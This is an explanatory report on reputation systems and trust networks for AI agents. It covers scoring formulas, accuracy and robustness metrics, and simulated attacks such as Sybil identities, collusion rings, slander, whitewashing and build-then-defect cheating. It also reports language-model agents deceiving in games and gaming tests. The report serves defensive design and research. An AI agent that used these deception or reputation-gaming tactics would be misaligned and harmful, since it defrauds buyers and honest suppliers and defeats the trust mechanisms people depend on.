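# Reputation and trust networks when AI agents deceive: accuracy and resistance to gaming

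## What is a reputation system for AI agents, and what does it mean to game one?

A reputation system turns records of past behaviour and reports from others into a judgement of how far to trust someone. Auction sites such as eBay were the first websites to run one. Buyers and sellers rate each other after a sale, and the site publishes the totals. Developers now propose the same arrangement for AI agents, especially language-model agents, programs that use a large language model to choose actions over several steps. When such an agent needs a service it cannot supply itself, it may have to choose a supplier from agents that neither it nor its owner has ever dealt with.

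How much agents must rely on reputation depends on who governs them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), a framework the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. An organisation that runs every agent in a system can trust them because it knows where they came from. Organisations that share a marketplace under agreed rules can rely on its operator to vouch for the participants. On the open internet, nobody vouches for strangers, so a careful agent must verify each claim or infer trustworthiness from past conduct. Reid and colleagues describe this inferred trust as manipulable. As in their framework, words such as "deceive" and "collude" here describe patterns of behaviour and their effects, without implying human intent.

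*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) gives the example of a buyer who wants a security audit of a smart contract (a program that holds and moves money on a blockchain) handling $10 million in assets. Two agents are available, and the buyer knows neither. The first, a debugging specialist, has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate. The second, which is newer, has completed 50 debugging tasks at 88% and 30 security audits at 85%. The buyer needs a rule for choosing between them based on these histories.

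### Own experience, other agents' reports, and chains of trust

A buyer can judge a candidate from its own dealings with that candidate and from what others report. *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* (Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru) calls these direct and indirect information. Direct information typically carries more weight, and no third party can forge it. However, most pairs of agents in a large market have never met, so a system that ignored reports would avoid most lies but leave most candidates without a score.

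Reports can also pass through several agents. A trust network is a graph whose nodes are agents and whose weighted links record how much one agent trusts, vouches for or has paid another. Jøsang (2007), in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, explains how such links combine. Alice needs a car mechanic and asks Bob. Bob doesn't know one, but he trusts Claire to know one, and Claire recommends Eric, who has repaired her car well. Alice can then derive some trust in Eric if the links meet two conditions. First, Claire's trust in Eric must be functional, meaning that she trusts him to do the job, while the links from Alice to Bob and from Bob to Claire must be referral trust, which is trust in someone's ability to recommend. Second, all three links must cover the same kind of work. If Alice trusts Bob to mind her child and Bob trusts Eric to fix his car, that gives Alice no reason to trust Eric.

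Trust weakens along the chain, so Alice should end up no more confident in Eric than Claire is. Jøsang adds that agents should pass on only first-hand evidence. If Claire tells both Bob and a neighbour about Eric, and each then reports this to Alice as his own opinion, Alice will count the same repair twice.

Reputation scores can be global or personal. A global score is the same for everyone who asks. EigenTrust, a method for file-sharing networks, computes global scores by repeatedly multiplying and adding trust values along the links of the whole network until each member's score settles. A personal score is computed by following links outward from the asker, so two askers may get different scores for the same agent. Global scores are useful to newcomers, who have no links yet, but an attacker who corrupts one misleads everyone who asks for it. Personal scores limit the damage to askers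 with some path of trust to the attacker, but an asker with few links gets little information from them.

Neither type of score is enough to decide whether to depend on an agent. Jøsang distinguishes between estimating how reliable something is and deciding to depend on it. For example, a person who refuses to climb down a frayed rope in a fire drill may sensibly use it in a real fire, although the rope is no stronger. When agents spend money, the same distinction is a reason for caution even if the score is good. *AgentValve* (2026), a design for controlling agents' payments, warns that a buyer who bases a payment decision directly on a global score may put an arbitrarily large sum at risk, because the reputation mechanism doesn't limit exposure.

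### The beta reputation score

Many systems build on a formula from Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*. They treat each deal with an agent as a draw from a process with an unknown probability of a good outcome. Before any evidence arrives, every probability between 0 and 1 counts as equally likely. After r good and s bad outcomes, Bayes' rule yields a beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and s + 1, and the score is the mean of that distribution:

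score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

An agent with no record scores 1/2. Eight good outcomes and two bad ones give 9/12, or 0.75. The system combines reports from several sources by adding up their good and bad counts, which makes it easy to change a score with false reports. Ten false good reports turn the record into 18 good and 2 bad, raising the score to 19/22, about 0.86. Eighteen false good reports would raise it to 0.90. Ten false bad reports instead would change the score more than ten false good ones, lowering it to 9/22, about 0.41.

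How far lies move a score depends on how much honest evidence stands behind it. The three records below all start at 0.75.

| Honest record | Score | After ten false good reports | After ten false bad reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 good, 0 bad | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.21 |
| 8 good, 2 bad | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| 80 good, 26 bad | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.69 |

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) therefore describes reputation by its level and its maturity, meaning the amount of evidence behind the level. A buyer who sees only the level cannot tell the first row of the table from the third.

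Jøsang and Ismail offer three refinements. The first discounts each report by the reputation of the agent that files it. A good report from a rater with three good outcomes and no bad ones counts as half a report, and one from a rater without any record counts as nothing, so ten new identities would add nothing to a score. The protection lasts only until those identities acquire records, which they may do by rating one another. The rule also weighs an agent's reports by its record as a trader. Jøsang later distinguished trust in an agent's trading (functional trust) from trust in its reports (referral trust).

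Another refinement gives old evidence less weight by multiplying the existing counts by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1 each time a new report arrives. An agent that behaves well 25 times and then fails five times in a row scores 0.81 without forgetting and 0.56 with a factor of 0.9. The drawback is that every agent's score rests on less evidence. At that factor, the counts never exceed the equivalent of ten outcomes, so even a flawless agent cannot score above about 0.92, and a short burst of false reports has more effect. The system can also weight feedback by the value of the deal, which stops an agent from building its reputation on low-value deals alone.

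### What a score takes for granted

Hoffman and colleagues judge a reputation system by how accurately its scores predict the quality of future interactions. A score can do that only if the agent keeps behaving as it has before, reports are honest, each identity lasts and belongs to a different party, and the record concerns the task at hand. Jøsang and Ismail acknowledge part of this when they state that their design assumes the system authenticates all agents and no agent can change identity. Gaming a reputation system means deliberately breaking one of these conditions so that an agent's score no longer matches how it will behave toward its next partner.

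In a build-then-defect attack, an agent deals honestly until others trust it, then cheats when the gain is large. This breaks the assumption that behaviour persists. Hoffman and colleagues call such agents traitors, and Reid and colleagues call the tactic last-mile betrayal. Every report about the agent may be true, and a buyer's own good experience with it is no protection, because the agent may have provided that experience to win the buyer's trust.

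False praise raises an agent's score without real experience to support it. A group of identities that agree to vouch for one another is called a collusion ring. False blame, or slander, lowers the score of an honest rival. A system that accepts only positive reports is immune to slander, but its honest members cannot warn others about a cheat. A system that reacts sharply to complaints punishes cheats quickly but gives slanderers more power.

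Reports can also mislead when no one is colluding. Ratings on eBay were almost always positive, and buyers' ratings correlated strongly with sellers'. *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce* (2002) cites these findings, by Resnick and colleagues, as a sign that users reciprocate and retaliate. When nearly every rating is positive, ratings give a buyer little help in choosing a seller, even if each rater is a real customer.

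Jøsang and Ismail recount a real fraud that combined false praise with build-then-defect. Three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings, partly by rating each other favourably and partly by making honest sales beforehand. The reputation system did not flag the fraud, but the buyer grew suspicious just before paying and the sale collapsed.

Sybil identities violate the condition of separateness. One party controls several identities and presents them as independent, so its single opinion looks like several. In the simplest version, which Reid and colleagues illustrate, an attacker uses identities A, B and C to report good dealings with its own identity D, and a buyer who looks up D sees what look like three satisfied customers. An attacker can also use Sybil identities to slander a competitor, or to fill a market with apparently unrelated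 suppliers that it owns.

In whitewashing, an agent drops an identity with a bad record and returns under a new one. Under the beta formula, an agent with two good outcomes and eight bad ones scores 0.25 and a newcomer scores 0.50, so the agent can double its score by starting again. Systems that record only complaints are more vulnerable because they give a newcomer the same standing as a member with years of good conduct. Lowering the starting score reduces the gain from a new identity but makes entry harder for honest newcomers. Gatta and colleagues model whether cheating and returning is profitable, which depends on what a new identity costs and how quickly the agent can rebuild a good reputation. An attacker may also take over an existing identity with a good reputation, which the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lists as reputation theft.

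The remaining condition is that the record concerns the task. A credential, which is a claim about an agent's identity, skill or record made by the agent itself or a third party, can be true and still mislead. In the security audit example, the debugging specialist scores 0.92 and the newer entrant 0.86 when the beta formula counts all of each candidate's outcomes. When it counts only security audits that human experts have checked, the newer entrant scores 0.83 and the specialist, which has no such audits, falls to 0.50. Chishti and colleagues conclude from this case that skill at one task does not show skill at another, and that a pass from an automated scanner is weaker evidence than a pass from an expert trying to find fault. They add that a record can also mislead when an agent learns to pass a known test without acquiring the competence that the test is supposed to detect.

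Attackers can combine these methods. Hoffman and colleagues describe an oscillation attack, in which colluders split into teams. One team cheats while another behaves well and uses its reports to keep the cheating team's scores up. When the cheating team loses its good reputation, the teams switch roles. At any moment, many members of the group have a good record and no visible tie to the misconduct. Hoffman and colleagues consider perfect defence against such coordination an open problem.

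### What changes when the parties are AI agents

All of these attacks existed before AI agents, but agents change how much the attacks cost and how fast they happen. Agents also weaken some of the checks that limited these attacks among people.

An operator can easily start many instances of an agent from one specification. Gatta and colleagues point out that the operator can also automate the work of running and coordinating them, which used to limit how many false accounts a person could maintain. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 human owners, or roughly 88 agents per owner, according to Reid and colleagues. A count of endorsing agents is therefore a very poor measure of how many people are behind them. The ratio does not measure fraud, since an owner may run many agents openly and for good reasons.

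Agents also transact much faster than people can handle disputes, cancellations or court cases, so they can build a record and exploit it before a person has looked at either. No one can dismiss or sue an agent. A sanction works only if it reaches the person or firm in control, and on an open network an agent may have no verifiable link to one. Reid and colleagues therefore make persistent identity a precondition for any reputation mechanism.

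AI agents make false testimony easier to produce and harder to spot. Reid and colleagues cite WOLF, a 2025 test by Agarwal and colleagues based on Werewolf, a party game in which some players hide their role and mislead the rest. Language-model agents in the deceiving role won 70% of games, although the game is roughly balanced among competent human players. Reid and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kraidia and colleagues (2026), in which adding one persuasive adversary to a debate among several agents lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Both studies examined conversation and did not directly test a reputation score, but their results are relevant to any system in which agents read one another's written reviews and decide what to believe.

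A language-model agent is a model plus the software that gives it tools and memory. An operator can replace the model but keep the agent's identity and score, so that the record describes a program that no longer runs. The change may be an innocent upgrade, or a way to sell cheaper work on the old model's reputation. A counterparty in another organisation normally cannot tell which, because it cannot see the agent's design or configuration.

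Honest agents also distort reputations, because language models tend to give praise more weight than criticism when they summarise what agents say about one another. A warning may therefore weaken as agents pass it on, even if none of them suppresses it. Reid and colleagues conclude that a workable system must both resist Sybil identities and reward agents for reporting bad experiences. As of August 2026, they knew of no deployed reputation system that did either, and no single operator has the authority to impose one on the open internet.

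## How are a trust network's accuracy and its resistance to gaming measured?

Researchers test a reputation system by comparing its scores with each agent's real behaviour, called the ground truth. They know the ground truth in a simulation because they set it, but they usually don't know it in a live market, where ratings are the main evidence and attackers may have written some of them. Recorded data, such as a log of payments between agents, captures real behaviour, but researchers must still find or add some misconduct to check whether a system detects it.

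A test should measure how closely the scores match ground truth when nobody is attacking, and how much an attacker must spend to make them less accurate. Either measurement alone can mislead. For example, a system that gives every agent a score of 0.5 can't be gamed, but its scores are useless for choosing a supplier.

### Measures of accuracy

The simplest measure is error against ground truth, the average gap between agents' scores and their true quality. In *A Simulation Software for the Evaluation of Vulnerabilities in Reputation Management Systems*, Agate, De Paola and colleagues (2021) also measure the error that comes from agents' reports. Their simulator includes an observer, the truth-holder, that has access to the real outcome of every deal and applies the network's scoring formula to those outcomes alone. The error is the gap between the observer's score and the network's score.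 Researchers need this comparison to tell whether lies caused a bad score or the formula would have been wrong even if every agent had told the truth.

Reputation scores can have a small average error and still not be useful. Suppose 98 of 100 agents succeed at 90% of their tasks and the other two succeed at 10%. A system that scores all 100 at 0.9 has an average error of only 0.016, but it doesn't help a buyer avoid the two bad agents.

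AUC measures ranking accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen deserving agent scores above a randomly chosen undeserving one, with ties counting as half. For example, suppose four honest agents score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and two deceivers score 0.65 and 0.3. The honest agent scores higher in seven of the eight possible pairs of an honest agent and a deceiver, so the AUC is 7/8, or 0.875. If false vouching then raises the first deceiver's score to 0.95, that deceiver outranks all four honest agents, while the other still ranks below them. The AUC falls to 4/8, or 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

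However, buyers choose from the top of a ranking, and AUC gives mistakes at the bottom the same weight as mistakes at the top. Top-k precision is the share of the k highest-scoring agents that are in fact trustworthy. In the example, the attack reduces top-one precision from 100% to zero but leaves top-four precision at 75%, so a researcher who looked only at the top four would miss the damage. The value of k should match the number of candidates that buyers consider.

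Neither measure reflects how much worse a wrong choice is than the best one. Routing regret measures this as the difference in competence between the best agent available and the agent the system trusts most, which gets the task. Suppose the four honest agents, from highest to lowest score, succeed at 85%, 90%, 70% and 60% of tasks, and each deceiver succeeds at 20%. Before the attack, the system sends the buyer to the 85% agent although the 90% agent is available, so the regret is 5 percentage points. After the attack, it sends the buyer to a deceiver, and the regret rises to 70 points.

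| Measure | Before false vouching | After false vouching |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| AUC | 0.875 | 0.50 |
| Top-one precision | 100% | 0% |
| Top-four precision | 75% | 75% |
| Routing regret | 0.05 | 0.70 |

The average error rises only slightly because five of the six scores are unchanged, but the changed score determines which agent gets the work.

Routing regret measures the buyer's loss but not harm to honest suppliers. Agate and colleagues measured such harm in simulated networks where agents are more willing to help those with good reputations. In their simulations, 40% of the agents slandered a single victim, which fulfilled 80% of the requests it received. In two of the three reputation systems tested, the share of the victim's own requests that others fulfilled dropped by 40%. Buyers might lose nothing in such a case if they can find an equally good supplier.

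### False alarms when cheats are rare

When a system flags suspected cheats, the share of flags that are right depends on how common cheats are. Suppose a detector catches 95% of Sybil identities and wrongly flags 5% of other identities. In a market with 10,000 identities, of which 2% are Sybils, it flags 190 of the 200 Sybils and 490 of the 9,800 other identities. Only 190 of its 680 flags, or about 28%, are right.

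The same detector would be right in 89% of its flags if 30% of the identities were Sybils. Its AUC and catch rate would be the same in both markets, so a designer who reports only those figures leaves out the chance that a flag is right, which is what an accused agent most needs to know. At 2% Sybils, cutting wrongful flags from 5% to 0.5% of non-Sybil identities would make about 79% of flags right. If that isn't possible, an operator can investigate flagged identities instead of banning them outright.

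Simulations often contain many more attackers than this. Zhang (2012), in *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors*, made either 30% or 70% of buyers dishonest, and Agate and colleagues mostly used between 10% and 40%. Such shares make sense for testing how much coordinated lying a score can withstand, but they probably overstate how often a flag would be correct in a market where attackers are rare.

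### Attack cost and breakdown point

Attack cost is the least an attacker must spend to reach a chosen score or rank. It depends heavily on the goal the researcher picks and the moves the attacker is allowed. Suppose the scores in the example come from the beta formula and each agent has 18 recorded outcomes. The deceiver at 0.65 then has 12 good outcomes and 6 bad ones. The table shows how many false reports it needs if the system counts each report in full.

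| Goal and method | False reports needed |
|---|---|
| Reach a score of 0.95 by praising itself | 120 |
| Reach first place by praising itself | 51 |
| Reach first place by slandering the three agents above it | 15 |
| Reach first place with 4 reports of praise and 9 of slander | 13 |

A researcher who tested only false praise would put the cost of first place at almost four times its real level.

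The researcher multiplies this count by the price of an accepted report to get the attack's cost in money. If anyone can file reports for free, 13 reports cost the attacker almost nothing. If each report requires a completed purchase, they cost whatever the attacker loses on 13 purchases. Whether this deters a cheat depends on how much first place is worth to them. An attack cost of $500 may protect a market in $5 tasks, but not one where a single fraud can bring in $10,000. *Robustness of Trust and Reputation Systems*, the abstract of a talk, argues that researchers need to know how important robustness is in a particular market before they set requirements for it.

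The breakdown point is the smallest share of false reports that can move a score to any value. If a system averages delivery times, which have no upper limit, one false report can raise the mean by any amount, so the breakdown point is practically zero. The median's breakdown point is about one half. When ratings must fall between 0 and 1, one false rating cannot move the mean very far, but each one moves it somewhat. If a supplier has ten honest ratings of 0.2 and an attacker adds five ratings of 1, the mean rises to 0.47 and the median stays at 0.2. With eleven false ratings, the median jumps to 1, so a median can look stable until shortly before it fails.

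A breakdown point is the share of false reports a rule can tolerate, so it does not measure how much an attacker must spend to reach that share. A rule that tolerates 49% false reports protects well when identities are expensive, but poorly if an attacker can create thousands for free.

Agate and colleagues use a similar measure in simulation, which is the smallest percentage of malicious agents that can make an attack succeed within half the length of the run. An attack succeeds if it raises a bad agent's reputation above half of the maximum or pushes a good agent's reputation below that level. The figure was 50% for the beta system. Neither false praise nor slander succeeded against CORE, a system for wireless networks in which devices forward one another's data. CORE shares only positive reports and gives old behaviour more weight than recent behaviour.

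That weighting left CORE open to a different attack, in which an agent alternates between good and bad periods. Agate and colleagues also measured how much of each cycle an agent could spend misbehaving and still keep its reputation above the threshold. The limit was about 17% under the beta system and 99% under CORE. They ran these tests to demonstrate their simulator, not to evaluate the systems, but the result is still a good reason to report resistance to each kind of attack separately.

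A single curve can show both accuracy and resistance to gaming by plotting accuracy against the resources an attacker uses. In the example with six agents, the AUC is 0.875 with no false reports. If the deceiver only praises itself, the AUC falls to 0.75 after 4 reports, 0.625 after 16 and 0.5 after 51. A system that gives every agent the same score has a flat line at 0.5. A useful defence has a curve that starts high and declines slowly. If the curves of two defences cross, the better choice depends on the resources attackers are likely to use.

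### How to simulate an attack

An experimenter can build a test in eight steps.

1. Choose the types of agent. Competence at the task and honesty in reporting should vary separately, as they do in Agate and colleagues' simulator, so that a reliable supplier can also be a slanderer.
2. Give each agent a hidden quality, such as its chance of completing a task. The spread of quality can affect the results. Güneş, Tran-Thanh and Norman, in *Identifying Vulnerabilities in Trust and Reputation Systems*, found that attacks on EigenTrust gained fewer places on average when suppliers were similar than when they varied widely.
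3. Decide who meets whom. If every buyer takes the supplier with the highest score, a few suppliers get all the work and the rest never build a record. Buyers can instead choose at random, with better odds for suppliers with better reputations. Yu (2016), in *Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques*, objects that existing trust research widely assumes a supplier can handle unlimited requests without any loss of performance. In practice, a good score may bring an honest supplier more work than it can do well.
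4. Decide who reports, and to whom. If every simulated buyer rates every deal, the system may have much more honest evidence than it would in a real market.
5. Set the attacker's goal, knowledge and budget. The budget may limit identities, reports or money. Knowledge includes whether the attacker can see other agents' records and the scoring formula.
6. Add the defence and fix its settings in advance. A designer who adjusts the settings after seeing the attack will make the defence look better than it is.
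7. Run the market without an attack, then run it again with the attack, using the same agents and the same random draws. The first run is the baseline. It also reveals defences that do damage on their own, for example by throwing away honest reports.
8. Repeat both runs many times with new random draws, and publish the spread of results as well as the average.

The agents in such a simulation may follow fixed rules, or language models may choose their actions. Fixed rules take less computing power and make the simulation easier to repeat, but agents that follow them can lie only in ways the experimenter has thought of.

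### The ART testbed and its critics

One of the earliest shared tests was the Agent Reputation and Trust (ART) testbed, which an international group of researchers specified in 2005. Agents in ART appraise paintings for clients. Each agent knows some artistic eras better than others and can ask other agents for their opinions on paintings outside its expertise. Accurate appraisers attract more clients and earn more, so an agent profits from knowing whose opinions to trust. Researchers used ART for experiments and competitions.

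ART was limited as a test of resistance to gaming because every agent both gave and requested appraisals, which made it difficult to isolate the effect of a dishonest buyer or seller. An agent's profit also didn't measure how much it would have cost an attacker to mislead that agent.

Kerr (2008), in a talk titled *Smart cheaters do prosper*, pointed out that designers often tested their own systems only against simple agents that cheat at random, without asking whether a motivated attacker could defeat them. Kerr and Cohen (2009), in a paper also titled *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, then combined several ways for sellers to cheat and, according to Zhang, defeated every system they examined. They also built TREET, a simulated marketplace that allows whitewashing because it separates accounts from the parties behind them.

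In 2009 Jøsang and Golbeck argued that most evidence of robustness came from simple simulations by the systems' own designers, and that these did not reliably show how a system would perform in a realistic environment. They also considered the ART testbed too inflexible to test many of the proposed systems. Irissappane, Jiang and Zhang (2012) added that neither ART nor the TREET testbed was designed to test systems against unfair ratings, and that testbeds often offered only one measure of performance.

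### Testing unfair ratings, alone and combined

Zhang responded to this criticism by running four well-known systems through the same six attacks. The simulated market has 20 buyers and 20 sellers, and half of the sellers are dishonest. One honest and one dishonest seller compete for about half of all purchases. Each buyer makes one purchase a day for 100 days. When an honest buyer deals with the two main competitors, it chooses the one with the higher reputation. The measure of robustness is based on their sales:

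robustness = (honest seller's sales − dishonest seller's sales) / (honest buyers × days × 0.5)

A value of 1 means honest buyers always chose the honest competitor, and −1 means they always chose the dishonest one. Values can fall just outside this range because the two sellers' share of purchases is only approximately half.

In the constant attack, dishonest buyers always praise dishonest sellers and slander honest ones. In the camouflage attack, they first give fair ratings to gain credibility. In the whitewashing attack, each dishonest buyer gives one false rating a day, each from a new account. Six of the 20 buyers are dishonest in these attacks. The Sybil versions have 14 dishonest buyers.

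The four systems handle suspicious ratings differently. The beta system, with a filter other researchers added later, deletes ratings from buyers who disagree too much with the majority. iCLUB groups buyers with similar ratings and keeps the group that agrees with the buyer who is asking. TRAVOS keeps all ratings but gives less weight to buyers whose past ratings do not fit the asker's own experience. The Personalized system also adjusts weights, comparing each buyer's ratings with the asker's and, where the asker has little experience, with the majority's.

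The table gives the average of 50 runs for each system, and for three combinations that Zhang then built.

| System | Constant | Camouflage | White-washing | Sybil | Sybil camouflage | Sybil whitewashing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta with filter | 0.84 | 0.87 | −0.48 | −0.98 | −0.63 | −0.60 |
| iCLUB | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.81 | −0.09 | 0.95 | −0.16 |
| TRAVOS | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.66 | −0.60 | −1.00 |
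| Personalized | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.67 | −1.00 |
| Personalized, then beta filter | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| TRAVOS, then iCLUB | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| TRAVOS, then beta filter | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.91 | −0.57 | 0.98 |

Every single system withstood the constant attack, but none withstood all six attacks, so a designer who tested only the constant attack could have called any of them robust. The averages also hide some instability. Against the Sybil attack, iCLUB's results had a standard deviation of 0.33, because a buyer could settle early on either competitor and stay with it.

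The beta filter failed against whitewashing even though attackers were a minority on any given day, because six attackers who change accounts daily leave about 600 accounts in 100 days, compared with 14 honest ones. The filter also came to work against honest buyers, because a buyer's many consistent ratings amount to a firm opinion that can differ sharply from a seller's corrupted average, while an account with a single rating rarely stands out. The dishonest seller's total sales overtook the honest seller's around day 45.

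TRAVOS and Personalized failed completely against Sybil whitewashing because accounts with one rating have almost no history to judge. Both systems reduce an attacker's weight only slightly, and that is not enough when attackers are in the majority. Zhang gives an example with one rating from each buyer, in which the 14 attackers each have a weight of 0.4 and the six honest buyers each have a weight of 0.6. The honest seller scores (0.6 × 6 + 1) / (0.4 × 14 + 0.6 × 6 + 2), or 0.41, and the dishonest seller scores 0.59. If the weights were 0.1 and 0.9, the honest seller would score 0.73 and the dishonest seller 0.27.

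Zhang's combinations use these small differences in weight. They first delete every buyer whose weight is even slightly below 0.5, then filter the remaining ratings. Three of the four combinations of this type withstood all six attacks. If a beta filter runs first instead, it may delete the honest ratings before the other system can weigh them. With the beta filter first and TRAVOS second, robustness to the Sybil attack was −1.01.

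These results are better evidence that some systems are vulnerable than that the combinations are robust. One successful attack shows a vulnerability, but a system that withstands six fixed attacks could still fail against a seventh. In the one combination that failed, TRAVOS followed by the beta filter, camouflage had raised most attackers' weights to slightly above the 0.5 cutoff, so they weren't removed. An attacker who knew the cutoff could aim for the same result against the other combinations, though Zhang did not test whether this would work. The tests also ignore the cost of accounts. Sybil whitewashing needs about 1,400 accounts over 100 days, and whether an attacker could afford them may depend on the market.

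### Why attackers must adapt to the defence

The experimenter writes a scripted attack in advance and does not change it in response to the defence. Designers build defences against attacks they know, so a test with the same attacks mostly confirms that the defence works as intended. Real attackers can watch what fails and try something else, so a fair test lets the attacker search for the attack that needs the fewest resources to succeed against the particular defence being tested.

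Güneş and colleagues automated this search. Their attacker sees all the evidence and knows the scoring rule. However, it controls only two of the 20 agents that file reports and can add only a limited number of false reports. A program generates many ways to distribute those reports, calculates how far each would raise the attacker in the ranking, and keeps the best. They ran it on the beta system with a filter, TRAVOS, EigenTrust, another statistical system called HABIT, and a simple average, repeating each condition 3,000 times.

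The attacker gained at least two places on average against every system, although the program tried only 1% of the attacks it was allowed to consider. EigenTrust and TRAVOS were significantly more vulnerable than the others, and many of the systems did poorly compared with the simple average. The most effective attacks mixed praise and slander and spread them over the attacker and its rivals. In one example with five suppliers, the attacker used one false report to praise itself, one to slander the second-placed supplier and three to slander the leader. Its own score rose only from 0.62 to 0.63, but it moved from third place to first because the leader fell from 0.72 to 0.62. A test for unusual jumps in an agent's own score would have missed this attack.

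The test assumes that the attacker knows everything, which is pessimistic but reasonable for a designer who wants to know the worst case. It also assumes, unrealistically, that using a reporter costs the attacker nothing, however trusted that reporter is. Güneş and colleagues suggest including such costs in the attacker's objective, so that the search would directly estimate attack cost. That estimate would still be an upper limit, because a better search might find a cheaper attack.

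Mathematical proof can sometimes settle questions that a search for attacks leaves open. Salehi-Abari and White (2010) proved that attackers who alternate between cooperating and cheating can always choose a cycle length that lets them exploit four published trust models indefinitely. Tests with a badly chosen cycle would have missed this. In *On Robustness of Trust Systems*, Muller, Liu and colleagues (2014) defined an attacker that can carry out any feasible attack. They proved that this single attacker can do anything a group of attackers can, so a proof of robustness against it would also cover collusion. Such a proof applies to a real market only if the market's rules and possible actions match the mathematical model.

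## Can an agent earn trust by consistent behaviour and then exploit it?

An agent can earn trust and then exploit it, because a patient cheat behaves like an honest agent until cheating is profitable. Suppose that, of 100 agents in a market, 85 are honest and competent, ten cheat in half of their deals, and five are waiting for a deal large enough to be worth cheating on. After ten small deals each, almost all of the ten frequent cheats have cheated at least once, and buyers can avoid them. The 90 or so agents with clean records still include all five patient cheats, whose share has risen from 5% to about 5.6%. Another hundred small deals would not lower that share, because the patient cheats would complete them honestly too.

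A long record therefore protects a buyer against careless and incompetent agents, but to guard against a patient cheat, the buyer needs to know whether the agent would profit from cheating on the next deal.

### When honesty pays

Suppose an agent earns a profit of h per round from honest work. The continuation factor d, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to the next round's profit relative to this round's, including the chance that it will still be trading. An agent that stays honest expects a total of

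h + dh + d²h + … = h/(1 − d)

Suppose an agent earns h in each round it behaves honestly, and values a dollar earned next round at d dollars now. If it cheats, it gains g this round instead of h, and nobody deals with it again. Honesty is at least as profitable as cheating if g is at most h/(1 − d). With h = $1 and d = 0.95, the limit is $20, so reputation alone gives the agent no reason to pass up a theft of $25.

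Now suppose the cheat can return under a new name after k rounds without profit. Its honest income resumes k + 1 rounds after the theft, so the cheat loses only the income in between. Honesty then pays only if

g ≤ h(1 − d^(k+1))/(1 − d)

With k = 5, the limit drops from 20 to about 5.3. This limit is the same for an agent that plans to steal g again each time it returns.

Weak or slow detection also lowers the limit. If the market catches only half of all thefts, even permanent exclusion deters only thefts of up to 10.5. If buyers take 14 rounds to learn that an agent has turned dishonest, it can steal in every one of those rounds, and the limit per theft is h/(1 − d^14), or about 2.

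These limits apply to an agent that cares only about profit. Other agents may stay honest even when cheating would be profitable, for example because their developers trained them to. But a buyer who knows only an agent's record can't tell which kind it is.

### Large deals, cycles and exits

The gain from cheating varies from deal to deal. An agent that cheats only when it can steal more than 20 will be honest in a thousand deals where it could steal 15, then cheat in one where it could steal 100. The thousand honest deals are weak evidence about the large one, because the possible gain was too small in all of them to make the agent cheat.

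An agent can also cheat repeatedly and stay in the market. If buyers accept any score above 0.8, an agent with a long record can cheat in almost one deal in five. If it earns 1 from each of four honest deals and 8 from cheating in the fifth, it averages 2.4 per deal. Salehi-Abari and White proved that an agent can use such cycles to exploit four kinds of trust model indefinitely, namely FIRE, Regret, a family of probabilistic models, and Yu and Singh's model. For a fifth, AER, they proved that no single finite cycle works forever, and showed that the number of cooperative acts needed to reach a given level of trust rises with each cycle. An honest agent that occasionally fails by accident could also need more cooperative acts each time to regain trust.

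An agent about to leave has no future profit to lose, so its continuation factor is zero and the limit falls to h, its honest profit on the current deal. Kerr and Cohen find this exit problem in most trust models and consider it extremely difficult to prevent. An AI agent's owner may plan to retire it next week without giving buyers any sign of this.

Sellers' histories on eBay fit the prediction that sellers cheat more when they have less future business to protect. *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortaçsu, 2010) found that sellers received more negative feedback just before leaving than they did on average over their time on the site. After a seller's first negative rating, weekly sales went from growing by 5% to shrinking by 8%, and further negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first. However, bad service for some other reason could also have driven sellers out,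 and buyers may complain more readily about a seller who already has a complaint. The data show that reputation affected sales, but not how many sellers planned their last frauds.

### Five trust models against strategic sellers

Kerr and Cohen simulated a market with 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random in half of their sales, and a third used a planned tactic. An honest seller kept a quarter of the price as profit. A seller that cheated delivered nothing and kept the full price, so it could match an honest seller's profit with a quarter of the sales. Buyers discovered the cheating 14 days after the purchase.

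Each run used one of five trust models:

- In Tran and Cohen's model, buyers learn only from their own purchases.
- The beta reputation system counts every buyer's reports in full, without the filter that Zhang tested.
- In TRAVOS, buyers consult other buyers' reports only when they have too little experience of their own.
- Yu and Singh's model also starts from the buyer's own experience, but collects reports through chains of neighbours and treats a lack of evidence differently from evidence of cheating.
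- In Basic Trunits, the market operator gives each seller units of trust and locks some of them up during every sale. Sellers gain units by honest sales, forfeit the locked units if they cheat, and cannot sell without enough of them.

The planned tactics exploit different weaknesses. In the reputation lag attack, sellers are honest for 45 days, cheat for 15 and then open new accounts. In the re-entry attack, they cheat from the start and keep replacing their accounts. In the value imbalance attack, they are honest in small sales and cheat in large ones. In the combined attack, they use all three tactics at once through separate accounts. The table gives the average cheat's profit as a percentage of the average honest seller's.

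| Trust model | Random cheating | Reputation lag | Re-entry | Value imbalance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen | 122% | 139% | 5,573% | 146% | 6,765% |
| Beta | 63% | 59% | 229% | 126% | 288% |
| TRAVOS | 58% | 74% | 310% | 225% | 613% |
| Yu and Singh | 82% | 270% | 263% | 200% | 723% |
| Basic Trunits | 0% | 101% | 292% | 35% | 578% |

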